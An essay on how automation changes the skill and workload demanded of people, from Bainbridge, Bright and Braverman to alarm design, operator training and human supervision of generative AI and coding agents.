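Pilots' experience suggests that something like this happens. Earl Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, wrote that high-technology cockpits required less physical work but a lot of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. His 1989 report for NASA found that pilots of a computerised airliner were generally enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload. In a later simulator comparison, airline crews flew a mission in either a traditional DC-9 or the MD-88, its computerised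 version. Performance differed little, but any differences favoured the DC-9, and its crews also rated their workload lower. Errors were about equally severe in both aircraft.

*Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* extends the concern beyond aircraft to operating theatres, space stations and nuclear plants. It also warns that new equipment can disrupt the methods people have developed for getting through busy periods.

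This is good evidence that automation can make the worst ten minutes of a job harder, but it doesn't show that automation must. Retyping a route is a burden because of how the crew communicates with the computer. A computer that accepted the new runway at the press of a button would relieve the pilot during those ten minutes as well as during the easier parts of the flight.

Findings on whether partly automated cars reduce drivers' mental workload are mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, and some studies report about the same workload as in manual driving. Where a car does need less attention, drivers may do something else. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, drivers of highly automated cars can turn to other tasks, but those who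 do know less about what is happening on the road. These drivers have an easier journey as long as they don't have to intervene.

### Bright's hump

All these experiments measure how well people do a given job. Employers also have to decide whom to hire, and in the 1950s many people assumed that automated factories would need a more skilled workforce. James Bright (1958) spent several years on research in automated plants and then challenged this assumption in *Does automation raise skill requirements?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* six years before Norbert Wiener made his own claim.

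Bright divided mechanisation into 17 levels, from the bare hand to machines that correct their own actions. Harry Braverman reproduces Bright's charts and quotes him at length in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). The skill required rises over the first four levels, where the worker controls the tool. A metalworker needs dexterity to use a file, but to use a power tool he or she must also become a machinist who knows how to adjust and direct a more complicated machine.

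The curve then turns down. From levels five to eight, a mechanism guides the cut, and a "machine operator" who loads the work and starts the machine is often good enough. Higher up, machines signal when they need attention. At the top levels, they measure their own output and correct themselves, so the worker contributes almost no physical or mental effort and mostly patrols. Bright called the whole curve a "hump". He said he was startled by how little upgrading he found and how often automation reduced the skill a plant's operators needed.

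Bright found that skilled work had moved to the repair shop only to a limited extent. One plant had 700 maintenance workers, 80 of them electricians, and its engineer needed just three or four people per shift who could repair electronics, or about 10 per cent of the electricians and 1 per cent of the maintenance force. At the most automatic small refinery in the United States in 1954, maintenance workers made up 21 per cent of the staff, compared with 50 to 60 per cent at conventional refineries. Some plants had substantially enlarged their maintenance staff, but in others the new machinery, though more complicated, was compact enough to need less upkeep.

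Bright's hump is the best evidence from Wiener's lifetime against a general rise in required skill, but it has two large gaps. Bright described a machine that needs no human help "for its normal functioning", whereas Bainbridge's argument is about abnormal functioning. Bright also studied the people who ran and repaired the machines, not the engineers who designed them, on whom Wiener placed the heaviest burden. Responsibility and education were partial exceptions in Bright's chart, because they did not clearly fall to nothing at the highest levels as the other contributions did.

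Bright's findings fit Wiener's older prediction, that routine judgement would lose its market value, rather better than they fit the later claim.

### Who gets the thinking

Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, thought that employers reduce workers' skill deliberately, by choosing machinery that separates decisions about the work from the work itself. Engineers and managers then make the decisions, he argued, and the people left on the shop floor become cheaper and easier to control. One of his examples is a coal-tar distillery in Lyons, where training a good distiller had taken about six months. By 1949, after the plant adopted continuous distillation with more sensitive instruments, training took three weeks.

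Braverman blamed capitalism for this, not the machines. He thought a small group of workers with an engineer's knowledge could run an automatic factory and share out the routine jobs, but that capitalism kept preventing it. On his account, automation may well require a lot of thought, but employers make sure few people get to do that thinking.

Chemical plant operators were a difficult case for Braverman, because other writers had described them as the new skilled workers. The British sociologist Joan Woodward argued that these operators had to absorb a great deal of information and act on it continuously, and that employers failed to recognise this as skill because it wasn't manual. Braverman replied that capitalist societies normally value intellectual skill above manual skill. If employers paid operators badly, he thought, the simplest explanation was that the job was not very skilled.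 According to US figures for 1971, even the best-paid class of chemical operator earned less than the lowest-paid class of maintenance mechanic.

Pay is a poor measure of how much a job demands. It also depends on bargaining power and on how many people can do the job, and a manager who sees only ordinary shifts may not notice what an operator knows about bad ones. Woodward reported that several firms could not find and keep people of high enough calibre at the wage they offered, which suggests the work required more than they were paying for. The distillery's three-week training time is harder to dismiss. It may not prepare someone for every emergency, but somebody at the plant evidently judged it enough for the job.

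Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, gave operators' thinking a larger role in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. She spent time in pulp and paper mills as computers took over the controls. Operators had known the process through direct physical experience. One operator used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire. In the new control rooms, they had to work out from numbers on screens what was happening in equipment they could no longer see, hear or touch. Zuboff called the old abilities action-centred skills and the new ones intellective skills, meaning abstract reasoning about the process from data.

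An operator could therefore lose one kind of skill and need another. Whether operators acquired the new kind depended on management. Zuboff observed that computers controlling a process also produce a detailed record of it, and she called this "informating". Managers could share this information and train operators to use it, or keep it to themselves and leave the operators to watch for alarms. Some resisted sharing because their authority rested on knowing more than their staff. Her findings at the mills support Braverman's point that the technology doesn't determine how employers divide the thinking, but they contradict any idea that automation only removes skill from the work.

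Case studies like these can't show what happened across a whole economy. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the research in the 1980s and found that studies of particular workplaces often reported that production jobs had come to require less skill, while statistics for all jobs showed little change or a slow rise. Both could be true if the mix of jobs changed. Suppose a firm has 80 machinists whose jobs require a skill level of 6 out of 10 and 20 engineers whose jobs require 9, for an average of 6.6. After automation it has 50 machine operators at 5 and 50 engineers at 8.5. Each kind of job requires less skill than before, but the average has risen to 6.75 because engineers are now half the workforce.

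Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019), a column by economists, argues that averages have hidden losses of this kind since the 1950s. Researchers usually compared white-collar staff with production workers, so they overlooked the decline of skilled crafts within production. The column's main concern is that people with little schooling used to learn valuable skills in those jobs and now have fewer places to learn them.

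### Which tasks the machine takes

In *Expertise*, the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that automation can raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks it removes. Bright and Braverman both wrote as if it mostly moved skill in one direction. Autor and Thompson note that most jobs combine tasks of different difficulty, and they assume that each worker has to do every task in the job that machines cannot. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If the machine takes over the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

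For example, computers took over many routine tasks from two kinds of clerk between 1980 and 2018, but the remaining work differed greatly between the two.

| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping, which was easy for this job | Compiling inventories and working out prices, which were hard for this job |
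| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
| Number of workers | 1.62 million, falling to 1.11 million | 0.54 million, rising to 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07, rising to $18.17 | $14.30, falling to $12.43 |

Pay rose by 39 per cent for the accounting clerks and fell by 13 per cent for the inventory clerks. Other things also changed over those 38 years, such as the amount of stock to handle, so the two cases are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it.

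For a test, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018, grouped into 303 occupations. They needed a measure of expertise that did not rely on anyone's opinion of the work, and used the rarity of the words in each task. Specialists tend to invent words for things that other people seldom discuss, so a description full of uncommon words, each typical of one subject, probably refers to expert work. A word's score is

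100 − 10 (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is roughly how often the word occurs in a million words of ordinary reading, adjusted downwards if it appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 69.5. A task's expertise is the average score of its words, and a job's expertise is the average of its tasks. Autor and Thompson then used a language model to match tasks that the two sets of descriptions worded differently, which told them which tasks each job had lost, kept or gained.

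They measure changes in expertise in standard deviations, based on how widely jobs differed in expertise in 1980. When a job's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, they found about 1.8 per cent higher pay and 5 per cent lower employment, compared with other jobs. But a job with 10 per cent more tasks had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent higher employment.

To isolate the effect of automation, they looked at routine tasks, which made up 66 per cent of the tasks that disappeared but only 17 per cent of those that employers added. They calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Relative pay then fell in jobs where this calculation predicted less expertise and rose in jobs where it predicted more. This is good evidence that the same wave of computers made some jobs more demanding and others less.

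The prediction about employment had weaker support. In the analysis of routine tasks, it held only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. They acknowledge that these occupations conflict with their model, which assumes that every job contains some simple work that machines can't do.

Their measure also works poorly for managers. Executives' tasks are described vaguely and in very ordinary words, such as "prepare plans", so the measure probably understates their expertise. Among managers, jobs with higher scores tended to pay less. This matters here because these are the planners and organisers whose work Wiener expected to become harder.

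Autor and Thompson say that their model concerns the highest expertise a job requires, while their data measure the average. This also makes it harder to use their results to settle Wiener's question, because the average can rise when the highest does not. Suppose a job has three tasks with difficulties of 2, 4 and 9, for an average of 5. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the average rises to 6.5, but the hardest task is still a 9, and anyone who could do the old job can do the new one. The two measures move together if workers in an occupation divide the tasks between them. For example, when an accounts office no longer needs juniors to copy figures, it stops hiring people who can do only that. But for a single clerk who always did everything, the job has become more concentrated, and perhaps more tiring, without requiring new knowledge.

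Across all jobs, the gains and losses in expertise nearly cancelled out. The average rose by 0.008 standard deviations a decade, or about 0.03 over the four decades, which would correspond to a pay rise of around half a per cent. These figures leave out people who moved into more expert occupations. But within occupations, the average hardly changed even as the personal computer and the internet arrived, which counts against the view that automation generally raises or generally lowers the demand on workers.

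Jobs can also gain tasks, so the effect of automation is hard to predict from the tasks a machine takes over. Autor and Thompson classify everything that bank tellers did in 1977 as routine. According to an article published by the IMF (2015), each branch needed fewer tellers after cash machines arrived, but banks opened 43 per cent more branches in urban areas, so the job survived. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial services. This work required different skills, though not obviously harder ones.

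Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They expect AI to raise the barriers to some elite occupations and open others to people who could not have entered them before. Those new entrants would have good reason to say that automation had made the work easier.

### Jobs with no operator left

Few lift passengers think of themselves as supervising an automatic machine. Early electric lifts had an attendant who worked the doors, controlled the speed with a lever and stopped the car level with the floor. Push-button controls gradually took over these tasks, and after the Second World War most building owners in the United States stopped employing attendants. The economist James Bessen later went through about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance was largely due to automation.

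Complete automation of a job is rare, but where it happens, Wiener's claim is almost entirely wrong. An elevator passenger only needs to know which floor to go to, and has no skill to keep up and nothing to monitor. If the car stops between floors, the passenger presses the alarm and waits.

The engineers who design lifts and the mechanics who inspect them do harder work than the attendants did, as Wiener might have pointed out. But they probably do far less thinking in total than the attendants they replaced, as is probably also true of the programmers who replaced fifty clerks in the earlier example.

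Lifts are unusually easy to automate this completely. Their purpose is simple enough to state in full, since a passenger who asks for the sixth floor has seldom left out a condition that matters. Most of the things that can go wrong are familiar, and engineers have guarded against the worst of them. If the car moves too fast, a governor triggers a brake that clamps it to its rails, and stopping is nearly always safe. A passenger can also tell at once if the lift has gone to the wrong floor, and can press another button.

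If any of these features is missing, as in an aircraft or Wiener's bottle factory, the demand on people may return. A machine that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, can be quick to stop and easy to run but have a purpose that is very hard for its owner to state.

Most automated jobs keep some human work, and for these the conditions are less strict. An operator needs less competence than before if the machine takes over the hardest tasks, as it did for inventory clerks, and nobody expects the operator to do them when it fails. In that event, either the process must shut down safely or someone else who has kept the skill must be available. Workload also falls if running the machine takes less effort than it saves, though a clumsy machine can add work at busy times even if it saves work on average.

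The operator may still be responsible for the outcome after automation has reduced the job's other demands. Bright's watchmen had little to do and didn't need to know much, but managers still wanted someone at the plant. When lifts were automated, responsibility moved from the attendant to the building's owner and the firm that maintains the machinery.

Automation may also fail to reduce the demand on people if owners use it to take on more, as the tank owner did by using a new controller to run a bigger plant. A developer who relies on automatic lifts to fill an eighty-storey tower needs specialists to work out how thousands of people will reach their desks by nine o'clock, which lift attendants never had to do.

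## Designs and training that help people stay in control

Wiener warned in *God and Golem, Inc.* that automation would not let people rest from thinking, and then discussed how people and machines should share their work. He wrote that machines are faster and more uniform, but people are better with vague ideas. A computer, he said, could do in a day what would take a team of human calculators a year. He recommended that we "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to the computer.

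Wiener belonged to a group that was designing artificial hands. Someone who loses a hand at the wrist still has most of the muscles that moved it, and electrodes on the forearm can pick up signals from those muscles to control motors. Pressure gauges in the artificial fingers can work vibrators on the skin, giving the wearer a substitute sense of touch. The wearer still decides on the movement and can feel the result, while the motors supply the force.

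### Choosing among a machine's drafts

Wiener thought a translating machine could offer many grammatical versions of each sentence and let an expert choose the one that best fitted the sense. He saw no need for it to produce a finished text for someone to correct. Similarly, a machine might pick out signs that help a doctor, but he saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis. He expected a machine that completed diagnoses by a fixed policy to cause illness and deaths sooner or later.

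Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, found that correcting a finished draft saved time and, to their surprise, improved quality in three language pairs. Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, compared this with a method closer to Wiener's idea. As professional translators typed, the program offered up to four continuations and revised the rest of the sentence to fit. Working this way was slower than correcting a draft, by 19 per cent for French into English and 22 per cent for English into German. Independent raters slightly preferred the results in English but found no reliable difference in German.

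The translators already knew how to correct drafts but were new to the interactive method, so this difference in practice may explain some of the gap. In a later three-week trial, *Synslator* (2023), ten experienced translators worked through 213,976 words, and those with interactive suggestions were 13 per cent more efficient.

Two editors came closer still to Wiener's proposal when they translated about 6,000 English sentences into French. For each sentence, they saw nine machine drafts sorted by an automatic quality score. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, found that the editors often overrode the score. The drafts closest to their final text came from a system that the score ranked only fifth on average. The editors were evidently not just accepting the top suggestion, but this doesn't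 prove that they chose well, because the drafts were compared with the editors' own text. Dogru (2026), in *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation*, reports that translation students who chose among four drafts also departed from the automatic scores.

Choosing still takes a lot of knowledge. According to *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025), the two editors had to research extensively to find the right technical terms. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised texts, found that subject experts corrected even poor drafts well, while translators did worse when the drafts were worse. Wiener's expert may handle far more text than before, but doesn't seem to need less expertise.

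A machine can also narrow a person's options and leave the final choice to them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. An AI system scored every possible action, and players could choose only among those that scored close to the best. The researchers adjusted how close an action had to be until players got the best results. Players with this help did about 30 per cent better than those without it, and just over 2 per cent better than the AI alone.

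Most of that gain came from the machine, and a player couldn't take a good action if the machine had left it out. That would be a serious drawback for a doctor who suspects a disease missing from the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also warns that settings tuned on one task and one group of experts may work badly when either changes slightly.

### The Fitts list and the objection to it

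Thirteen years before Wiener's book, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors listed what people and machines each do best, in a report on air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all 11 items. On the list, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

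Fitts's report said that nobody could foresee what machines might do later, and machines have since overtaken people on several of these items. Fitts also saw a deeper problem, which was that once psychologists understand exactly how people do something, engineers should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better. By 1962 he was saying that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

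Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the whole approach. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automating part of a job changes the rest of it, because people have to change their skills and routines to work with the machine. On the Royal Majesty, for example, whose grounding *On Your Watch* analyses, satellite navigation took over finding the ship's position but gave the officers the new task of checking that the receiver still had a signal.

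De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers still have to decide which functions to automate, and critics of the list don't say which. They also point out that the 1951 report was less naive than its reputation suggests. It warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose manual skill, and advised "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. The critics seem right about what the list leaves out, but designers can still start with the list if they then ask what new tasks each choice creates and who will do them.

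Experiments with generative AI give some support to dividing the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better on average than people alone. But where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. Pairs tended to do better when they split the task into parts, though this finding was exploratory and the studies differed in other ways.

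An earlier analysis by the same team, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, found that people and AI working together helped when the person was the stronger partner and hurt when the AI was. These results measure performance while the machine works, not whether people keep the skills to manage without it.

### Alarms

An invented plant fault can show what the main remedies do. A chemical reaction in a tank gives off heat, and cooling water keeps the tank at 80 degrees. Above 110 degrees the reaction runs out of control. Mineral scale is slowly blocking the cooling pipe. The cooling valve starts half open, and the controller compensates for the blockage by opening it another percentage point each hour. After 50 hours the valve is fully open. The temperature then rises by half a degree a minute, so it will reach 110 degrees in an hour.

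People are poor at watching for rare faults, so Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms for anything that someone must notice quickly and, if necessary, alarms to show that other alarms had failed. She had little faith in making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also rejected staging extra computer failures to keep operators attentive, because the failures would make operators stop trusting the system.

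An alarm at 85 degrees would leave the operator of the tank 50 minutes to act. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor the things they control for unusual movements, since a controller's corrections can hide a fault. An alarm when the valve is 70 per cent open would go off after 20 hours, which is 30 hours before the temperature starts to rise. But it might also go off on hot days, when the cooling water is warmer and the valve has to open further.

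When the tank does overheat, one blocked pipe may set off alarms for temperature, pressure, cooling flow and product quality. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, and wanted some form of alarm analysis. A program might put the low cooling flow at the top of the screen and group the other alarms beneath it as likely consequences. The crew of Air France 447 lacked this help; their screen mostly listed consequences.

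Alarm analysis requires engineers to know in advance which faults cause which alarms. If a pressure valve on the tank also sticks, a program that attributes high pressure to the blocked pipe could hide the second fault. The operator therefore has to understand how the program groups alarms well enough to recognize when the grouping might be wrong.

### Failing obviously and deciding at a human pace

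Some machines keep working after a partial failure, only less well. Lists in the Fitts tradition count this "graceful degradation" as a human strength, but Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously instead, because graceful degradation makes failures hard to notice. If the tank's thermometer breaks, the controller could estimate the temperature from past readings, much as the Royal Majesty's receiver estimated the ship's position, and an operator might not find out for hours. The failure is harder to overlook if the controller sounds an alarm and stops adjusting the valve.

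If a controller disconnects, the operator has to take over suddenly. This went badly on Air France 447, even though it was obvious that the autopilot had disconnected. It may be better for the controller to keep the process steady for a few minutes, if it safely can, while making it very clear that it is relying on an estimate.

When operators must check a machine's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wanted the machine to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. Operators who disagree with a decision can then trace it back to find the step they disagree with.

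Suppose the plant spends £2 million a year on energy. A program that adjusts hundreds of settings every second would save 5 per cent, while one that changes a few settings every ten minutes, by rules the operators know, would save 3 per cent. The second program follows Bainbridge's rule but saves £40,000 a year less. It is worth it if it lets operators prevent mistakes that would cost more than that, and if no cheaper check, such as reading a thermometer, would catch them.

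### Displays that show how the process works

Ordinary control panels show readings one by one and leave the operator to work out how they fit together. Ecological interface design, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, displays the physical relationships that should hold between the readings. For example, a line might join the reading for a valve's opening to the reading for cooling flow, and lie level when the flow is what that opening should produce. As scale builds up in the pipe, less water flows than expected and the line tilts. An operator who has never seen a blocked pipe can still see that too little water is getting through.

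Vicente and his colleagues tested such displays on a simulated plant that heated water in two tanks. The displays helped mainly when something went wrong, and in normal operation people did about as well with a conventional display.

These displays require more of designers, who have to know which relationships matter and install instruments to measure them. The line would be useless without a flow meter. Bainbridge, writing before Vicente and Rasmussen, had raised doubts about sophisticated displays. People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so operators might learn less about the plant from a display that makes everything easy to take in. They might also be lost if the screens failed in an emergency. She called it "ironic but sensible" to wire the most important readings directly to separate instruments and use the computer for detail. She also thought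 operators should not have to switch between screens in the middle of a decision.

### Handing work back to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does, usually by taking on tasks when the operator is busy and handing them back when the operator is less busy. The early trials that Bainbridge reviewed gave mixed support. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather and similar conditions, perhaps because the autopilot was handling those conditions. But they planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because they no longer had to steer.

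People may also resist help when they need it most. In a study of human intervention that Bainbridge quotes, people left most of the responsibility to the computer when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy, the reverse of what designers had hoped. With adaptive systems, an operator also has to know at every moment which tasks the computer is doing and how. People need time to switch from watching to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves.

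But handing work back to people can make them better monitors. In 1996 Parasuraman and two colleagues tested this in a flight simulation like the one in his complacency experiment. Some participants took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes and then returned it to the machine. Afterwards they caught more of the machine's failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout.

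Bainbridge's simpler suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. At 15 minutes a shift and 220 shifts a year, each operator would get 55 hours of practice a year. Manual control could also expose hidden faults. An operator who took over the tank's cooling after 30 hours would find that the valve had to be 80 per cent open instead of 50, and might look for the cause.

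The owner may lose some output while operators practise manual control, and someone has to judge when it is safe for them to do so. Practice during normal operation also leaves gaps in their skills, as the pilots in Casner's study found when they had to navigate without the computer.

### Training for faults that nobody has seen

Bainbridge thought operators must practise on a simulator if they cannot control the real plant manually. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. They can learn to recognise some faults with steady readings from pictures of the control panel. To learn to spot the blocked pipe, they would need a simulator that changes over time, because the warning is the slow movement of the valve.

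No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers don't know about, so Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators can practise on faults known only to the trainer, solving problems with the information they have. In the tank, one useful strategy would be to compare the heat going in with the heat coming out, which works whether the fault is a blocked pipe, a weak pump or warm cooling water.

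Surprise seems to be an important part of training, and the Air France 447 pilots' stall exercises had lacked it. But Casner's tests with faulty instruments suggest that practice doesn't guarantee the right habits.

### Which failures to keep away from people

Even a well-trained operator with good displays needs time to respond. Bainbridge therefore decided who or what should handle a failure by looking at how fast it develops and how much it costs to stop the process. The table applies her rules to different ways the invented tank could lose its cooling.

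| Type of failure | Who should respond | Loss of cooling in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The machine shuts the process down | Stopping spoils a £500 batch |
| The process can run for several minutes while someone thinks | The operator works out the cause and responds | The pipe slowly blocks, leaving an hour |
| There is time to act but little time to think | A highly practised operator, with automatic help if there are too many steps | The pump stops, leaving 90 seconds |
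| The failure takes seconds and gives no warning | The machine responds automatically | The pipe bursts, leaving three seconds |

If stopping costs only £500, the machine should shut the tank down in all these cases, and people can look for the cause afterwards. The other rows matter when stopping is dangerous or very expensive.

When the pump stops, the temperature rises by 20 degrees a minute. The alarm at 85 degrees sounds after 15 seconds, which leaves 75 seconds to respond. If a safe response takes six actions of 20 seconds each, the operator can complete only three, so the machine has to do the other three. Bainbridge thought that well-drilled responses could "buy time", but only if operators practised often on a realistic simulator. Engineers would also have to understand what could go wrong well enough to be sure that the drills covered every category of failure.

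Being in control beforehand wouldn't help the operator deal with a burst pipe either, because the earlier readings give no warning. Bainbridge thought a process that can fail this suddenly needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

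## Supervising generative AI and AI agents

The operator of an automatic plant can check a controller against a thermometer. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code, and AI agents use such models to carry out long tasks with little help. People who supervise these systems have to judge the work itself, such as a legal summary or several thousand lines of code, and they seldom have an instrument that shows whether it is right.

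### Old ironies in new tools

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and adds five ironies of her own:

- AI is less intelligent than its name suggests, so people still have to make up for its failings.
- The more a system learns and adapts, the harder it is to understand. It has no written rules that a user could read, and its behaviour may change once the user has got used to it.
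- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its weaknesses.
- Its biases are hard to see, and people who read its recommendation first tend to look for evidence that agrees with it.
- The more naturally it writes, the harder it is to know how far to trust it, because fluent prose hides where the information came from and how old it is.

People usually compensate for an unreliable system by watching it more closely when it is likely to struggle, but they can do this only if they know when they have lost track. Endsley cites a review of 37 studies that found very little connection between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, although 45 per cent reported more complacency.

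The first irony has held up poorly. Endsley expected that AI would not take over tasks completely, but by late 2026 AI agents could do research-level physics calculations without hints, and a mathematician working with an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The other four ironies don't depend on AI being weak and may get worse as it improves. But they matter only if someone still has to correct the AI, a condition that also applied to Bainbridge's argument.

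Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, give four reasons why generative AI tools can make people less productive: the tools shift people from writing to reviewing, add new chores such as composing prompts, interrupt people with suggestions, and make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. In one study they cite, programmers with an AI assistant failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. A programmer in another study said of generated code, "I don't see the error immediately".

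Most of this evidence concerns assistants that suggested code while a programmer typed. With agents, the person often interrupts the machine rather than the other way around. But reviewing has probably become a bigger part of the job, because an agent may return a whole program instead of a few lines.

### Less effort, by people's own account

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. Participants reported whether they had thought critically about each task and whether AI had made six mental activities, such as analysing and evaluating, take more or less effort.

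They mostly reported less effort. People were less likely to report thinking critically if they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to if they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. Their remaining effort shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answer to the job, and overseeing the task as a whole.

Lee and colleagues worry that people will lose the ability to solve problems independently, and they cite Bainbridge on judgement that weakens without practice. They surveyed people only once, so they can't show that this is happening. They also can't tell whether people were wrong to trust the AI, because they did not assess the finished work. Someone who asks for a routine e-mail, for example, may have good reason not to think hard about the reply.

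Perceived workload therefore seems to fall, but the confident workers tended to report more effort in evaluating and applying the AI's answers, possibly because they knew enough to find things to check. A low workload can mean that the AI has made the task easier, or that its user lacks the competence to see what is wrong. In either case, the person who sends the work out is still responsible for it.

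### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

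For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They needed 119, yet afterwards they believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger savings than the developers had.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Some developers found the work less strenuous with AI, so their workload may have fallen even though the task took longer. This might be why they misjudged how long it took.

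These tools are long out of date. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both results are uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

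The true saving is probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

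People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, though the reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between believed and measured results in the first trial.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. If the estimates are right, those contributors didn't have enough time in the day to go through the code as closely as someone who wrote it by hand.

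Some developers in METR's second trial couldn't easily say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. In Parasuraman's flight experiments, people with other work to do were worse at catching failures than people who only had to watch. Each task may take a developer less effort, but supervising several at once can use up the effort saved and makes it easier to miss a fault. Neither METR trial measured how much a developer needs to know to supervise a current agent well.

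### From approving each step to interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for the user's approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise it as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

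On Sheridan's scale, these users move from level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves, to something like level 7, where it acts and then reports. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that these users are still monitoring the work. This is plausible, but only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns.

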